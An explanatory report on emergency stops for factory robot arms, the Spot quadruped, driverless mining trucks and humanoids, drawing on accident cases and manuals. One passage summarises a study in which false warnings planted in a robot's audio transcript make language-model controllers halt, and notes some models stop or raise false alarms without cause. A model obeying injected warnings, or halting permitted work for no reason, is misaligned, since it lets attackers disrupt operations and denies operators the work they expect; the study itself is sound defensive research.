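Having co-workers nearby may not protect the victim either. In June 2016, Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at the car-parts maker Ajin USA in Alabama, entered a cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault, according to OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023). A robot arm started unexpectedly and struck her, and she died the next day, according to *JOON, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a judge's decision from OSHRC, the commission that reviews OSHA's penalties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts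 Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* does not mention anyone pressing a stop, and even a co-worker with a hand near a button might have reacted too late.

### A stop that covered the wrong zone

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician on a line that made trailer hitches, stopped a robot before she entered its work area. She was 57, according to Michigan's workplace safety regulator (MIOSHA, 2015). Both sides in a later lawsuit agreed on the most likely course of events on 7 July 2015, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan describes in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021).

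The line had six enclosed zones with movable walls between them. A worker who wanted to enter a zone pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised the walls around it, while the other zones kept running.

A robot in zone 150 had got stuck while reaching over a lowered wall into zone 140 to pick up a finished hitch. Holbrook shut down zone 150 and went in. To free the robot, she had to steer it with its pendant from inside zone 140. She should have walked round to that zone's door and pressed the button there, but she climbed over the wall, which the stuck robot had kept from rising. Zone 140 was therefore still running and open to zone 130 on its other side. After she moved the stuck robot, the sensors apparently registered a fixture as empty when it still held a hitch. A robot from zone 130 reached in with a new hitch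 and crushed her head.

The stop the victim used worked as designed, but it covered only zone 150, and the robot that killed her belonged to zone 130. Within hours, programmers changed the line so that opening any door shut down all three zones.

Prodomax, the company that built the line, argued that it could not have foreseen that she would climb over the wall. The judge disagreed, because the walls were there partly to keep people from crossing between zones. From a platform in zone 150, the lowered wall was only 94 cm high. Stopping one zone at a time lets the rest of the line keep running, but it makes sense only if people cannot cross between zones. If a worker can climb from one zone into the next, a single stop should halt both.

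### Compressed air that remains after a stop

Compressed air, as well as electricity, can move a robot's arm. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) lists an accident in which an operator was looking for a fault in a metal-plating robot. The operator moved its arm into a stopped position, which triggered the emergency stop, and this delayed the venting of a compressed-air reservoir. When the robot was then switched to its return mode, the arm moved suddenly and jammed the operator's thumb against part of the structure.

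OSHA does not describe the valves, but probably the reservoir stayed under pressure while the arm was stopped, and the return command then let the air into the cylinder all at once. According to OSHA's technical manual, grippers typically use compressed air at 80 to 90 pounds per square inch, or about 6 bar. At that pressure, a piston 5 cm across pushes with nearly 1,200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 120 kg load.

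Venting all the air at every stop might make a gripper drop its part or a raised cylinder sink. A better design vents only the cylinders whose movement could hurt someone, keeps the gripper closed, and refills the system slowly at restart. Hydraulic accumulators, which store oil under pressure, need similar care, as do springs and raised loads. OSHA's guidelines call for neutralizing springs and accumulators before anyone services the robot.

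### Freeing a trapped person

Cutting a robot's power may not free a person it has trapped. The motors of an electric arm stop pushing, but its brakes can keep the arm pressed into the victim's chest. On a hydraulic robot, closed valves can do the same by trapping oil under pressure. The victim may be unable to breathe until somebody moves the arm back a few centimetres.

Rescuers can drive the arm away with the teach pendant, which can move even a heavy arm slowly and in small steps. But the arm needs power to move, so if someone has pressed the emergency stop, the rescuers must first make sure the robot is in manual mode and then reset the stop. They also need to know which key moves which joint in which direction, because the wrong key drives the arm further into the victim.

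Pendants have a poor record in these rescues. In 1984, several attempts to free the operator with the robot's own pendant failed, and the director of manufacturing freed him with a pendant from another robot. Etherton and Collins put his release at about 30 minutes after he was trapped. His neighbour had gone to check on him after 10 to 15 minutes, so at least half of that time passed after he was found.

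In 1986, co-workers raised the arm with the pendant, but the victim was already near death. The foreman's pendant needed a code that nobody else on his shift knew. An employee put the robot in manual mode, and the rescuers blocked the press so that it could not close, then waited for someone from another shift. Michigan State University reports that in another Michigan death, co-workers could not reposition a transfer robot with a pendant.

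A code keeps untrained people from moving the robot, but if the only person who knows it is trapped under the arm, nobody else can move the robot to free them. At least two people on every shift should know the code and have practised a rescue. After the 1986 death, the plant taught basic operation of the robot to people who only worked nearby.

Rescuers can instead move the arm without its motors. OSHA's 1987 guidelines call for robots that let a person move every axis by hand without drive power. Many electric arms have buttons for this purpose, which release the brakes by sending them current while the motors stay off. On some arms these buttons need the controller's power supply, so a rescuer who turns off the main switch may disable them.

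Releasing a brake can also kill a victim who is underneath the arm, because the joint may sink under its own weight and press harder. Rescuers therefore first support the arm with a hoist or a strap, since nobody can hold up an arm built for a 450 kg load by hand. They then release one joint at a time and pull the arm away.

Sanderson and colleagues suggest programming the robot to reverse when it meets an obstruction, and mention an American manufacturer that had already developed such a system. Reversing could release a victim within seconds, before anyone else has noticed. But it depends on the robot's own software, and in a crowded cell the robot might hit someone else as it reverses.

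### Lockout before entry

Lockout means isolating a machine from its energy sources and locking them off before anyone goes in. Suppose a technician has to replace a gripper. She shuts the robot down, opens its main switch, closes the air valve and puts her own padlock on each. Then she vents the remaining air, supports anything that could fall, and tries to start the robot to check that it won't start. If two colleagues join her, they add their own padlocks, and nobody can restore the power until all three have come out and removed their locks.

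An emergency stop does much less than a lockout, which isolates the machine from its energy and keeps it isolated. In *An OSHA View on Robot Safety* (2022), Price and Marcinko distinguish the power circuit, which feeds the motors, from the control circuit, which sends commands to the power circuit. Push-buttons and gate interlocks belong to the control circuit, so they don't isolate the machine from its energy. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots*, an article in a safety magazine, retells an OSHA case in which opening a gate turned the robots off but didn't lock them out, so anyone inside was still in danger if the robots came back on.

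OSHA's 1987 guidelines describe a case in which a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. A padlock on the switch would have prevented this. On Holbrook's line, the procedure known as lockout meant putting a tagged lock on the zone door so that it could not close. This kept the zone's robots from resuming automatic operation but did not lock out their energy source.

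Lockout takes time, and some jobs need the power on. Holbrook, for example, could not have steered the stuck robot with its main switch off. US rules exempt minor servicing during production if it is routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Price and Marcinko acknowledge that newer computer-based controls conflict with OSHA's lockout standard, which the agency was planning to revise in 2022.

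The reasons given for not locking out robot cells are long start-ups and lost programs. Backup batteries for the memory and a separate power supply for the controller can solve much of this, but they do not help when small faults keep recurring. In the 15 minutes before the arm struck Elsea, workers at Ajin entered cells at least five times without lockout while supervisors looked on, according to the Department of Justice. If each lockout and restart had taken five minutes, those entries would have stopped production for at least 25 minutes. Ajin had a duty to enforce the rule, and it pleaded guilty to a wilful violation and received the maximum fine of $500,000. But workers will always be under pressure to skip a rule that interrupts them every few minutes, so the plant also has to repair the unreliable sensor or move it to where they can reach it from outside the fence.

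### Deaths, injuries and bypassed safeguards

The early counts of robot accidents are small, and the recent US figures on safeguards cover all kinds of machines.

| Count | Period and method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 deaths, 4 of them in Japan | Published cases up to the mid-1980s, compared by Sanderson and colleagues | Misses deaths that nobody published |
| 36 injuries in Sweden, 15 of them during repair, programming or set-up | Case series from 1984, cited by Sanderson and colleagues | Does not show how often a stop worked |
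| Unauthorized entry in 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden | Surveys from 1977 and 1984, cited by CDC | Excludes deaths |
| 1,878 US citations for lockout and 1,279 for machine guarding | OSHA inspections in fiscal year 2021, from Price and Marcinko | Covers all machines and only violations that inspectors found |

The Japanese percentage may be based on very few people. Sanderson and colleagues mention 18 injuries from the same 1977 source, and if those were the whole sample, 11.2% would be two people. The old figures also come from a time when robots were rare. The United States had about 6,200 industrial robots in 1982, according to CDC, whereas OSHA's manual reports more than 40,000 installations in 2018 alone. The table gives neither a current death toll nor a rate that applies to today's factories.

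Price and Marcinko found two citations from 2020 to 2022 that referred to robot standards, both issued after deaths. In one case, a robot completing an automatic cycle pinned a worker against a guardrail, much as happened in 1984. This is not a count of robot deaths either, since OSHA can cite an employer under other rules, as it did in Elsea's case.

The entries at Ajin are a direct count of how often workers bypassed safeguards, but they cover only 15 minutes at one plant, and officials examined those minutes because someone died. The citations show that lockout violations are common, but they don't measure what share of workers skip lockout or how often they do so without consequences.

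No one can tell from the data how often an emergency stop has prevented harm. Investigators arrive after an injury, so almost all their files describe cases in which the stop failed, came too late or was never used. If a worker presses the button in time to protect a colleague, there is usually no accident to report. The robot's controller may log the press, but not whether the reason was a person in danger, a jammed part or the end of a shift. To estimate the benefit, a plant would have to record after every press who was in danger and where the arm was heading.

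## Boston Dynamics Spot: a stop that triggers when contact is lost

In a factory cell, a cable connects the stop buttons to the robot arm, and the arm stops if the cable breaks. Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, has no such cable. An operator steers it from a tablet over Wi-Fi or lets it repeat a recorded route by itself. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023), it weighs 32.7 kg and walks at up to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk human pace.

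The operator's tablet keeps sending Spot permission to move, and Spot's software stop triggers when that permission fails to arrive. The robot therefore stops if the tablet's battery dies. If the software stop relied on a "stop" message instead, Spot would receive no message whether the battery had died or the operator had no reason to stop it.

| What happens | Robot that waits for a stop message | Robot that needs continuing permission |
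|---|---|---|
| The tablet's battery dies | Keeps walking | Stops when its timer runs out |
| The robot walks out of radio range | Keeps walking, and no stop can reach it | Stops when its timer runs out |
| The Wi-Fi drops out briefly, with nobody in danger | Keeps walking | May stop for no reason |
| The operator leaves the tablet on and walks away | Keeps walking | Keeps walking |

Permission to move works like the current in the factory circuit. Pressing "stop" while the link is down has no effect, but the robot stops anyway because it no longer receives check-ins.

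### How the check-ins work

According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, a program first sends the robot a list of the devices that must check in, with a timeout for each. The devices, such as a tablet and a laptop, then register. In the client code from Boston Dynamics (2023), each device starts by sending a stop command, so the motors stay off until someone deliberately allows them to run.

After that, each device checks in three times per timeout by default, or once a second if the timeout is 3 seconds. Every valid check-in restarts the robot's countdown for that device. A valid check-in returns the number from the robot's last reply with every binary digit flipped, so that 0110 becomes 1001. A message delayed in the network contains the answer to an old number, so it does not restart the countdown. A correct answer confirms only that a program at the other end is running and receiving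 the robot's replies. It doesn't work as a password, because anyone who knows the rule can work it out.

Each check-in also carries one of three stop levels. "None" permits motor power but does not switch it on. "Settle then cut" makes the robot try to stop and sit down before losing motor power, and "cut" removes the power immediately. When the operator presses "stop", the client code sends the new level at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled check-in. The motors may have power only while every listed device is checking in on time with "none", so any one device can stop the robot. Adding devices increases the number of false stops. For example, three devices that each lose contact twice a day cause six false stops a day.

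The client code sends check-ins in the background, so a tablet left on a bench allows the robot to keep operating even when nobody is watching. Developers can add their own test before each check-in. They could, for example, require the operator to hold down a button, much like the enabling switch on a factory pendant.

### Sitting before the power goes off

Spot balances actively, so it needs powered motors to stay upright. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that the robot drops if power is cut abruptly and encourages developers to let it sit first where possible. "Settle then cut" resembles a category 1 stop, and "cut" resembles a category 0 stop. The top of Spot's body is about 61 cm above the ground when it walks and 19 cm when it sits. Without power on flat ground, Spot mostly sinks straight down, whereas a two-legged robot may topple. On a slope or stairs, Spot may also tip over.

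If Spot loses contact with its controller, Boston Dynamics has it sit after 3 seconds and turn off its motors after 8. Sitting requires working legs and balance software, and a fault in either may be the reason someone wants to stop the robot, so there needs to be a fallback that depends on neither. Turning off the motors should also stop a robot that has failed to sit.

Stairs are an exception. If Spot loses contact on a staircase, it first tries to leave, and may walk up or down regardless of other commands. That is reasonable, because a limp robot could tumble down the stairs, but anyone on them would be near a robot that is still moving after it should have stopped. Boston Dynamics tells people to keep off stairs where Spot is active and to stay at least 2 m from the bottom.

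Spot can also carry an arm, which goes limp along with the legs in a category 0 stop. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) explains that a stiff arm might flail or keep the robot from settling into a stable position. Operators should leave 1.2 m in front of and behind the robot for the stop, and 2 m on each side.

Rainbow Robotics' four-legged robot has two emergency controls that do different things, according to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*. The button on the robot's back makes the joints resist movement and stop responding to commands, so the robot may settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all motors. Someone who has practised with only one button may be surprised by what the other does.

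### Choosing the timeout

At 1.5 metres per second, a robot can walk 0.75 m between the last valid check-in and the stop if the timeout is 0.5 seconds, or 4.5 m if it is 3 seconds. The distance it walks after contact breaks is usually shorter, because part of the countdown has already passed. With a 3-second timeout and a check-in every second, that distance is between 3 and 4.5 m. The robot then needs room to come to rest. Boston Dynamics gives a maximum of 1 m on flat ground for the hardware stop, and the software "cut" probably needs about as much.

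A short timeout causes false stops on a poor network. Suppose Spot loses its connection for one second each time it switches Wi-Fi access points, and it switches 20 times during a typical 90-minute battery life. A 0.5-second timeout stops the robot 20 times, or once every four and a half minutes on average, while a 3-second timeout causes no false stops.

An operator who has to restart a robot every few minutes will be tempted to lengthen the timeout. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) for the one device whose messages Spot's firmware verifies. At that setting, the battery would run out long before a loss of contact triggered the stop.

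It is better to choose the timeout based on the space available. If people may come within 2 m of the robot's path and stopping takes 1 m, the robot can travel the other metre before the timeout expires. That allows a timeout of about 0.67 seconds at 1.5 metres per second, or 2 seconds at Spot's slow setting of 0.5 metres per second. Where Wi-Fi is patchy, operators can therefore slow the robot and use a longer timeout, which avoids many false stops without reducing safety. They can also improve the coverage or keep the robot out of the gaps. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety*, written for users of a mapping scanner that Spot can carry, advises against operating where communications are poor or unknown.

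A newer service lets developers set several responses to a loss of contact, each after a different delay. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts walking back to recover the connection after 15, turns off its motors after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. At 1.5 metres per second, it could walk 22.5 m before turning round and another 15 m before the motors went off. The delay makes sense in an empty tunnel, where a robot that sat down at the first gap in coverage would be stranded out of radio contact. In a corridor with people, nobody could stop the robot by radio for those 25 seconds.

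### How independent the stop is

The software stop relies on the robot's own computers to receive the check-ins and make the robot sit. Firmware also verifies the check-ins of one device, in the role labeled "PDB_rooted". PDB probably stands for power distribution board, the circuit board that supplies the motors. If so, a crash of the main software would keep the check-ins from reaching the board, and the board would cut the power.

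The stop is weaker against a program that keeps running but does the wrong thing. Any program with sufficient access can register itself as a device that must check in, and the client code includes a function that replaces the whole list of such devices with a single one. Changing the list while Spot is walking cuts the motor power, but a program could make the change before Spot sets off, and its own check-ins would then be enough to let Spot move. To guard against this, the lab rules of UW Robot Learning (2023), a university group, require the tablet to be set up as an emergency stop during outdoor tests, even when another program is driving Spot.

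The check-ins have also been optional since software version 3.3. In earlier versions, Spot could not power its motors without them. Someone who takes over a Spot from another team should therefore switch off the tablet in an empty room and see whether the robot stops.

Spot's hardware cut-off is in the ports on its back, where users attach sensors and other equipment. Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* describes two pins that must stay connected for the motors to have power. If a button or a loose plug breaks the connection, the robot disables all its motors immediately, without waiting for a message.

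Boston Dynamics gives this cut-off a safety rating of performance level c and lists a response time of at most 200 milliseconds and a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. For a fleet of 100 robots that each walk 2,000 hours a year, that means about one dangerous failure every four and a half years. The cut-off has a "Category 1" structure, which uses proven components but can fail from a single fault. The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual* gives a higher rating, level d and Category 3, for the pendant button on a wheeled robot, which brakes under power before disconnecting its motors.

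Not every Spot has a button connected to the cut-off. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Spec Sheet* (2020) lists only an emergency stop "enabled through controller", and the 2023 manual describes a physical button as optional. IMechE, the British engineering institution, reports that a hardware update added one, and DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes a button at the rear of the robot. A port with only a plain cap has no button, and the cap keeps the two pins connected.

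Spot's software stop is therefore not an independent stop path, although it halts the robot after many radio faults and probably some computer crashes. The hardware cut-off is independent of the motion software, but a person has to reach the button. A buyer who needs an independent stop that works from a distance could connect a safety-rated radio receiver to the port. The receiver would open the contact when it lost its own signal. Mines use radio stops to halt every truck on a site.

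### Who can stop Spot and who can restart it

Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) says that anyone who operates Spot needs an account from its owner. This keeps strangers from driving the robot, but also from sending it a software stop. The owner can give more people a stop control with the program in Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint*, which puts a red STOP button on a computer screen.

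To stop Spot, a bystander without an account needs to press a button on the robot itself. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* (2019) tells people to stay 2 m away from a powered Spot unless they are pressing its motor lockout or power button. If Spot is walking, the bystander has to catch up with it and reach over its moving legs to press either button.

Boston Dynamics also says that people should use the emergency stop only when they can fully see Spot and its surroundings, because the robot may fall. This advice is hard to reconcile with ISO's principle that the person at the button should not have to consider the consequences. On level ground with nobody beside the robot, a fall matters little, and people should press without hesitating. On slopes, it is safer to set rules beforehand, as UW Robot Learning does by allowing nobody downhill of the robot and requiring at least two people at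 outdoor tests.

After someone resets the hardware stop, either the tablet or a program can send the command to restart the motors. If a site's operators want someone to look at the robot first, they must make that rule themselves.

### When the stop is a sentence

A bystander who can't reach a button can still shout. Some newer robots choose their actions with a language model, which receives a transcript of what the microphone picks up. The model then has to decide whether a warning is real.

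Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested how easily false warnings stop a robot controlled by a language model. They gave four models a picture of a household scene, a task and a sound transcript, and had them choose among 25 actions. They inserted short false warnings into the transcript. Averaged over all models and settings, a single warning made the model stop in 1.7% to 33.9% of trials, depending on the wording. The highest rate, in longer conversations, was 98.3%. Two different warnings were at least twice as effective as the same one repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence.

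Steinberg and Gal also tried seven sets of instructions, most of them telling the model to be more sceptical. Every set that reduced false stops also reduced the response to genuine hazards. Some models stopped less often but spent time acknowledging warnings or raising false alarms instead. One model did one or the other in 9.8% to 59.8% of trials even without a false warning, so the attack does not explain all the lost work. The tests simulated the model's decisions and did not use a physical robot.

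False warnings in the audio stopped the robot less often when the operator's instructions came as text through a separate channel (2.2% to 3.9% of trials) than when both arrived as audio (4.9% to 14%).

A model can wrongly accept or reject a spoken "stop". An opened contact or a missed check-in stops the robot regardless of the model's output, although this also means that anyone who jams the Wi-Fi can stop a Spot that depends on check-ins. A robot that responds to speech should therefore treat a shout as a reason to pause, and keep its button and check-ins outside the model's control. It should never release a stop in response to a spoken instruction, because a loudspeaker could give that instruction too.

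## Driverless mining trucks: stop transmitters carried by the people on site

People in mines with driverless haul trucks carry a stop button with them. A bystander can catch up with Spot and press the button on its back, but trying that with a haul truck would be dangerous, because it weighs hundreds of tonnes when loaded and may be travelling at 60 km/h. Caterpillar calls its portable transmitter the A-Stop, short for autonomous stop. According to Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line*, everyone who enters the area where the trucks operate carries one.

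### What a press does

Caterpillar's *Autonomous Stop (A-Stop) System for Autonomous Hauling* (2012) describes a hand-held transmitter that sends a radio signal to every driverless truck within about 300 m. The signal doesn't travel over the mine's network, so it works even if MineStar, the company's fleet-control system, can't reach the trucks. Each truck that receives it immediately begins a controlled stop and flashes its lights. The transmitter keeps sending until the person carrying it presses a reset button, so a truck that drives into range in the meantime should stop too.

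Every truck has two receivers on separate data circuits, and each sends the truck a regular "heartbeat" message until a stop command arrives. The truck also tests the system periodically, including the antenna, and alerts the MineStar operator of any fault. The A-Stop is therefore independent of the mine's network and the control room. Whether it also works after the truck's driving software has crashed depends on which computer applies the brakes, which Caterpillar's instruction does not specify.

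The weak point is the link between the person and the truck. The transmitter sends nothing until someone presses a button, so if its battery is flat, the trucks presumably keep driving. Lights on the transmitter warn of a low or faulty battery, but the carrier has to look at them. The transmitter also goes to sleep after 24 hours without use, so anyone who collects one after a few days off should test it first.

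Regular check-ins like Spot's would solve the battery problem but wouldn't suit a mine. A truck on a long haul road would stop each time it drove out of someone's 300 m range, even if it was entering another person's. A loss-of-signal stop makes more sense for the mine's own network, which is supposed to reach the trucks everywhere, and some driverless trucks do stop when they lose that network.

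### Which trucks stop

The A-Stop's span of control is a circle of about 28 hectares around the person carrying it. It stops every driverless truck in the circle, so the person doesn't need to know which one is dangerous. Water carts, graders and other vehicles with drivers can keep moving.

To stop a single truck, somebody has to identify it. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) quotes a controller who says that one person looks after 25 trucks on average. If a worker radios "stop the truck on the ramp", the controller has to work out which truck that is, perhaps while answering another call. In May 2018, workers in Western Australia saw a driverless drilling rig approaching a crewed one and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 m short. Drilling rigs are slow, but a truck at 60 km/h would cover 167 m during a ten-second call.

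Stopping every truck is simpler, but if 25 trucks stand still for 15 minutes, the mine loses more than six truck-hours, compared with a quarter of an hour if only one stops. The controller then has to send all 25 back to work. When nobody is near the danger, it can be better to deal with one truck first. SafetyLine's *Reportable incidents* describes a driverless truck that seemed to be smoking. The control room sent it to park away from the main haul road, and the mine stopped its operations only when the smoke continued.

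A transmitter's range can also be too short. In January 2018, lightning struck a driverless truck and one of its tyres exploded. The mine stopped all its driverless trucks and kept people 400 m away. Nobody could have used an A-Stop from that distance to halt another truck approaching the damaged one. A mine therefore also needs a site-wide stop in the control room. The ISO standard for autonomous mining machines (ISO, 2017) has separate clauses for an "all-stop system" and a "remote stop system".

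Where different buttons stop different machines, ISO 13850 requires that a person can tell at the button itself which machines it stops, and can easily connect the button with the hazard. On a production line, a label or a coloured zone can show this. A transmitter's range has no visible edge, and a pit wall may block the signal well within 300 m. The best substitute is the A-Stop's test function. When the carrier holds the test button for at least two seconds, every truck that receives the signal honks. If a truck in plain view stays silent, she should assume that she can't stop it. However, she may not notice a silent truck while five others are honking.

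### From entry to restart

Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), does not describe portable transmitters. It calls for controlled access, systems that fail to a safe state, and emergency procedures for isolating all or part of the area and shutting down the machines. A mine could combine the code with Caterpillar's instruction in a six-step stop procedure, here for a fitter who has to repair a pump beside a haul road:

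1. Entry permission: The fitter tells the control room where she is going and waits until the controller has closed that area to trucks.
2. Transmitter check: She looks at the battery lights and holds the test button until the trucks she can see have honked.
3. Press: If a truck comes towards her, she presses the A-Stop first and calls the control room afterwards.
4. Confirmation of standstill: She and the controller agree on which trucks have stopped and check that a stop command is holding each of them.
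5. Investigation: Someone finds out why the truck came, while every transmitter that sent a stop remains uncleared.
6. Restart: A person named in advance checks that everyone is clear of the trucks and tells the controller that they may move.

Workers sometimes skip the first step. In October 2025, the Government of British Columbia (2025) recorded a worker entering an active autonomous zone without proper lockout or exclusion zones.

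The A-Stop enforces part of the last step. Pressing reset only ends the transmission. Each truck records which transmitters have stopped it and stays put until all of them have sent a separate "clear" signal. The clear signals work like the personal padlocks in a lockout. Even after the last clear signal, the truck doesn't resume its old task. The MineStar operator has to assign a new one.

That operator may be in an office far from the mine and unable to see someone standing behind a truck. The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists the risk of restarting a vehicle remotely without adequate awareness of its surroundings. The person who gives permission to restart should therefore be at the scene, or at least in contact with everyone who is.

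A worker who drives a stopped truck away by hand also needs the controller's permission. In October 2018, a worker restarted a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it into the path of another. The first truck was not yet broadcasting its position, so the second didn't detect it in time. Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that every component had worked as intended and that the driver had received no notice of the delay.

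### Two trucks that were not under a stop

Seeing that a truck's wheels aren't turning isn't enough to confirm that it is at a standstill. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, then the state's mining regulator, describes an incident in December 2019 in which a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two driverless trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to drive them away manually.

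The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact with the network. The control system had placed a "safety bubble" around those vehicles, which the trucks were not allowed to enter. Everyone assumed that the trucks themselves had lost contact, but they were still connected. Staff believed that no truck could resume by itself, so they deactivated the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped out of the way.

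The trucks were in "exception" mode, waiting for an obstacle to clear. They would have been safe to approach only in "suspended" mode. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but neither operator noticed them. DMIRS also suspects that earlier communication problems had made people less wary.

DMIRS doesn't mention a portable transmitter. With a system like Caterpillar's, pressing the stop button before the operators approached would have held both trucks until somebody cleared the stop and assigned a new task, whatever happened to the bubble. This would have disrupted little, since the trucks were already standing still.

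A truck can also roll without any command. Mining Monthly's *The case of the driverless truck* describes a crewed truck in New South Wales, despite its title. The operator climbed out and activated the emergency stop and the isolation switch at ground level. The truck then rolled forward about 50 m, hit a bank of earth and rolled back about 17 m. The state's regulator found that the operator had not parked it in a stable position. Confirming that a truck is at a standstill should therefore include checking its brakes and the slope.

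### Stopping distance on dry and wet roads

If the brakes take hold one second after a person notices a truck moving at 60 km/h, the truck travels 17 m before it starts to slow. If it then slows at 2 m/s², it needs another 69 m to stop, for a total of 86 m. One second is optimistic, and if the person takes three seconds to notice the truck, find the button and press it, the total rises to about 119 m.

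Tyres grip less on a wet road. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report a slide in July 2017 that gives a rough idea of how much braking can remain. An empty truck was descending a curved 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost traction. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its path and braked as hard as it could, but took another four seconds to stop against a bank of earth. Its average deceleration over those four seconds was only about 0.6 m/s², partly because gravity cancels 1.2 m/s² of braking on such a slope.

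| Road | Braking | Distance from 60 km/h | Distance from 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and level (assumed) | 2 m/s² | 86 m | 26 m |
| Wet and level (assumed) | 1 m/s² | 156 m | 43 m |
| Wet 7-degree ramp (estimated from the 2017 slide) | 0.6 m/s² | 248 m | 66 m |

All the distances include the one-second delay. In the worst case, a truck that receives the signal at the edge of the A-Stop's range stops about 50 m from the person who pressed the button. If the pit wall cuts the range to 200 m, the truck reaches that person before it stops. Halving the truck's speed shortens the stopping distance on the same ramp by 182 m, far more than any faster button could.

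The table also assumes that the truck travels in a straight line, but hard braking on a wet road can push it out of its lane. In February 2016, a truck that had lost traction on a freshly watered road braked heavily, slid about 20 m and ended up 4 m outside its lane. A study cited by Haight and Burgess-Limerick reported that trucks at BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia stopped immediately when they lost their network connection and frequently left their lanes as a result. A site-wide stop in the rain exposes every moving truck to this risk at once.

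Hesitating when a truck is heading for someone would still be wrong. The better remedy is to slow the trucks before anyone needs to stop them. The trucks at Jimblebar couldn't detect a wet road, so they depended on people to set lower speed limits. A controller in a distant office can't feel the road either, so they need reports from the pit.

### What caused the collisions

In March 2019, an empty truck at Jimblebar lost traction as a storm passed and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Nobody was hurt. Stop buttons are of little use once a truck is sliding, because the brakes can't slow it more than the tyres' grip allows.

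In August 2014, a driverless truck and a crewed water cart collided at the same mine. The control room had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection that was in the control system but not marked on the ground, and the cart was coming the other way. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries. He had a screen that showed the truck's intended path, but he wasn't fully aware of where it was going. By the time he realized, a stop transmitter would probably not have stopped the truck any sooner than its own braking did. Signposting the intersection might have prevented the collision.

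Communication loss played a part in a collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, when a slow-moving driverless truck hit a parked one. *Not so autonomous*, an article on Mining.com, reports that the Wi-Fi is believed to have dropped out, while Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. In a fuller account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the driverless truck was reversing and stopped when it lost contact. When the Wi-Fi returned, the driverless truck detected the parked truck behind it and stayed where it was, but then reversed into it. If that account is right, the loss-of-signal stop worked, and the failure came when the truck restarted.

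Driverless trucks have continued to slide since then. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) lists two loaded ones that slid in the week spanning the end of February and the start of March 2026, one of them into the oncoming lane.

### Evidence on how well the transmitters work

There is no public count of how often people press these transmitters or how often a press fails. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless trucks in Western Australia's database for January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's path, and seven of those ended in a collision. Another ten involved a loss of traction. None of the summaries they quote describes anyone pressing a portable transmitter.

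The general safety figures are good. Rio Tinto reports 0.27 near-collisions per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its crewed ones, although the sites may differ in other ways. Caterpillar's *Cat MineStar Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* claims more than 11 years without a reported injury. But these figures mostly reflect how the trucks drive and how few people are near them, so they are little evidence of whether the stop transmitters work.

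Western Australia's code requires a report when a moving machine fails to stop on command from the control room or its own control system, but doesn't mention commands from a portable transmitter. Mines could collect data on transmitter failures with little extra work. Caterpillar's trucks already record which transmitter stopped them, and a fitter who tests her transmitter before each entry could note how many of the trucks in sight failed to honk.

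## Humanoid robots: stopping a machine that falls when its power is cut

A humanoid robot has two legs and two arms and is roughly as tall as a person. Unlike a haul truck stopped on level ground, it stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections. If someone presses a category 0 emergency stop, the motors lose their torque and the robot falls. Although the stop has worked as intended, a person beside the robot may be in more danger than before.

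*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineers' association. The usual safe state for a factory arm is to have every joint braked and the power off, but the study group warns that designers of a humanoid have to assume a locked pose is unstable. It also points out that on a machine that balances actively, designers can make hazards from falling less likely or less severe but can't eliminate them.

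### How hard a falling robot hits

Suppose a robot weighs 70 kg, is 1.7 m tall and tips over its feet like a rigid, uniform rod. That is slightly larger than the average humanoid, which Prather and Keller put at 66 kg and 1.63 m. The rod's centre of mass starts 0.85 m above the floor and ends on it, so the fall releases this much energy:

E = m × g × L/2 = 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 580 J

All of this energy goes into rotation about the feet. The moment of inertia of a rod about its end is mL²/3, so ½ × (mL²/3) × ω² = mgL/2, and the rod reaches the floor turning at ω = √(3g/L). The head is a distance L from the feet, which gives its speed:

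v = ωL = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s

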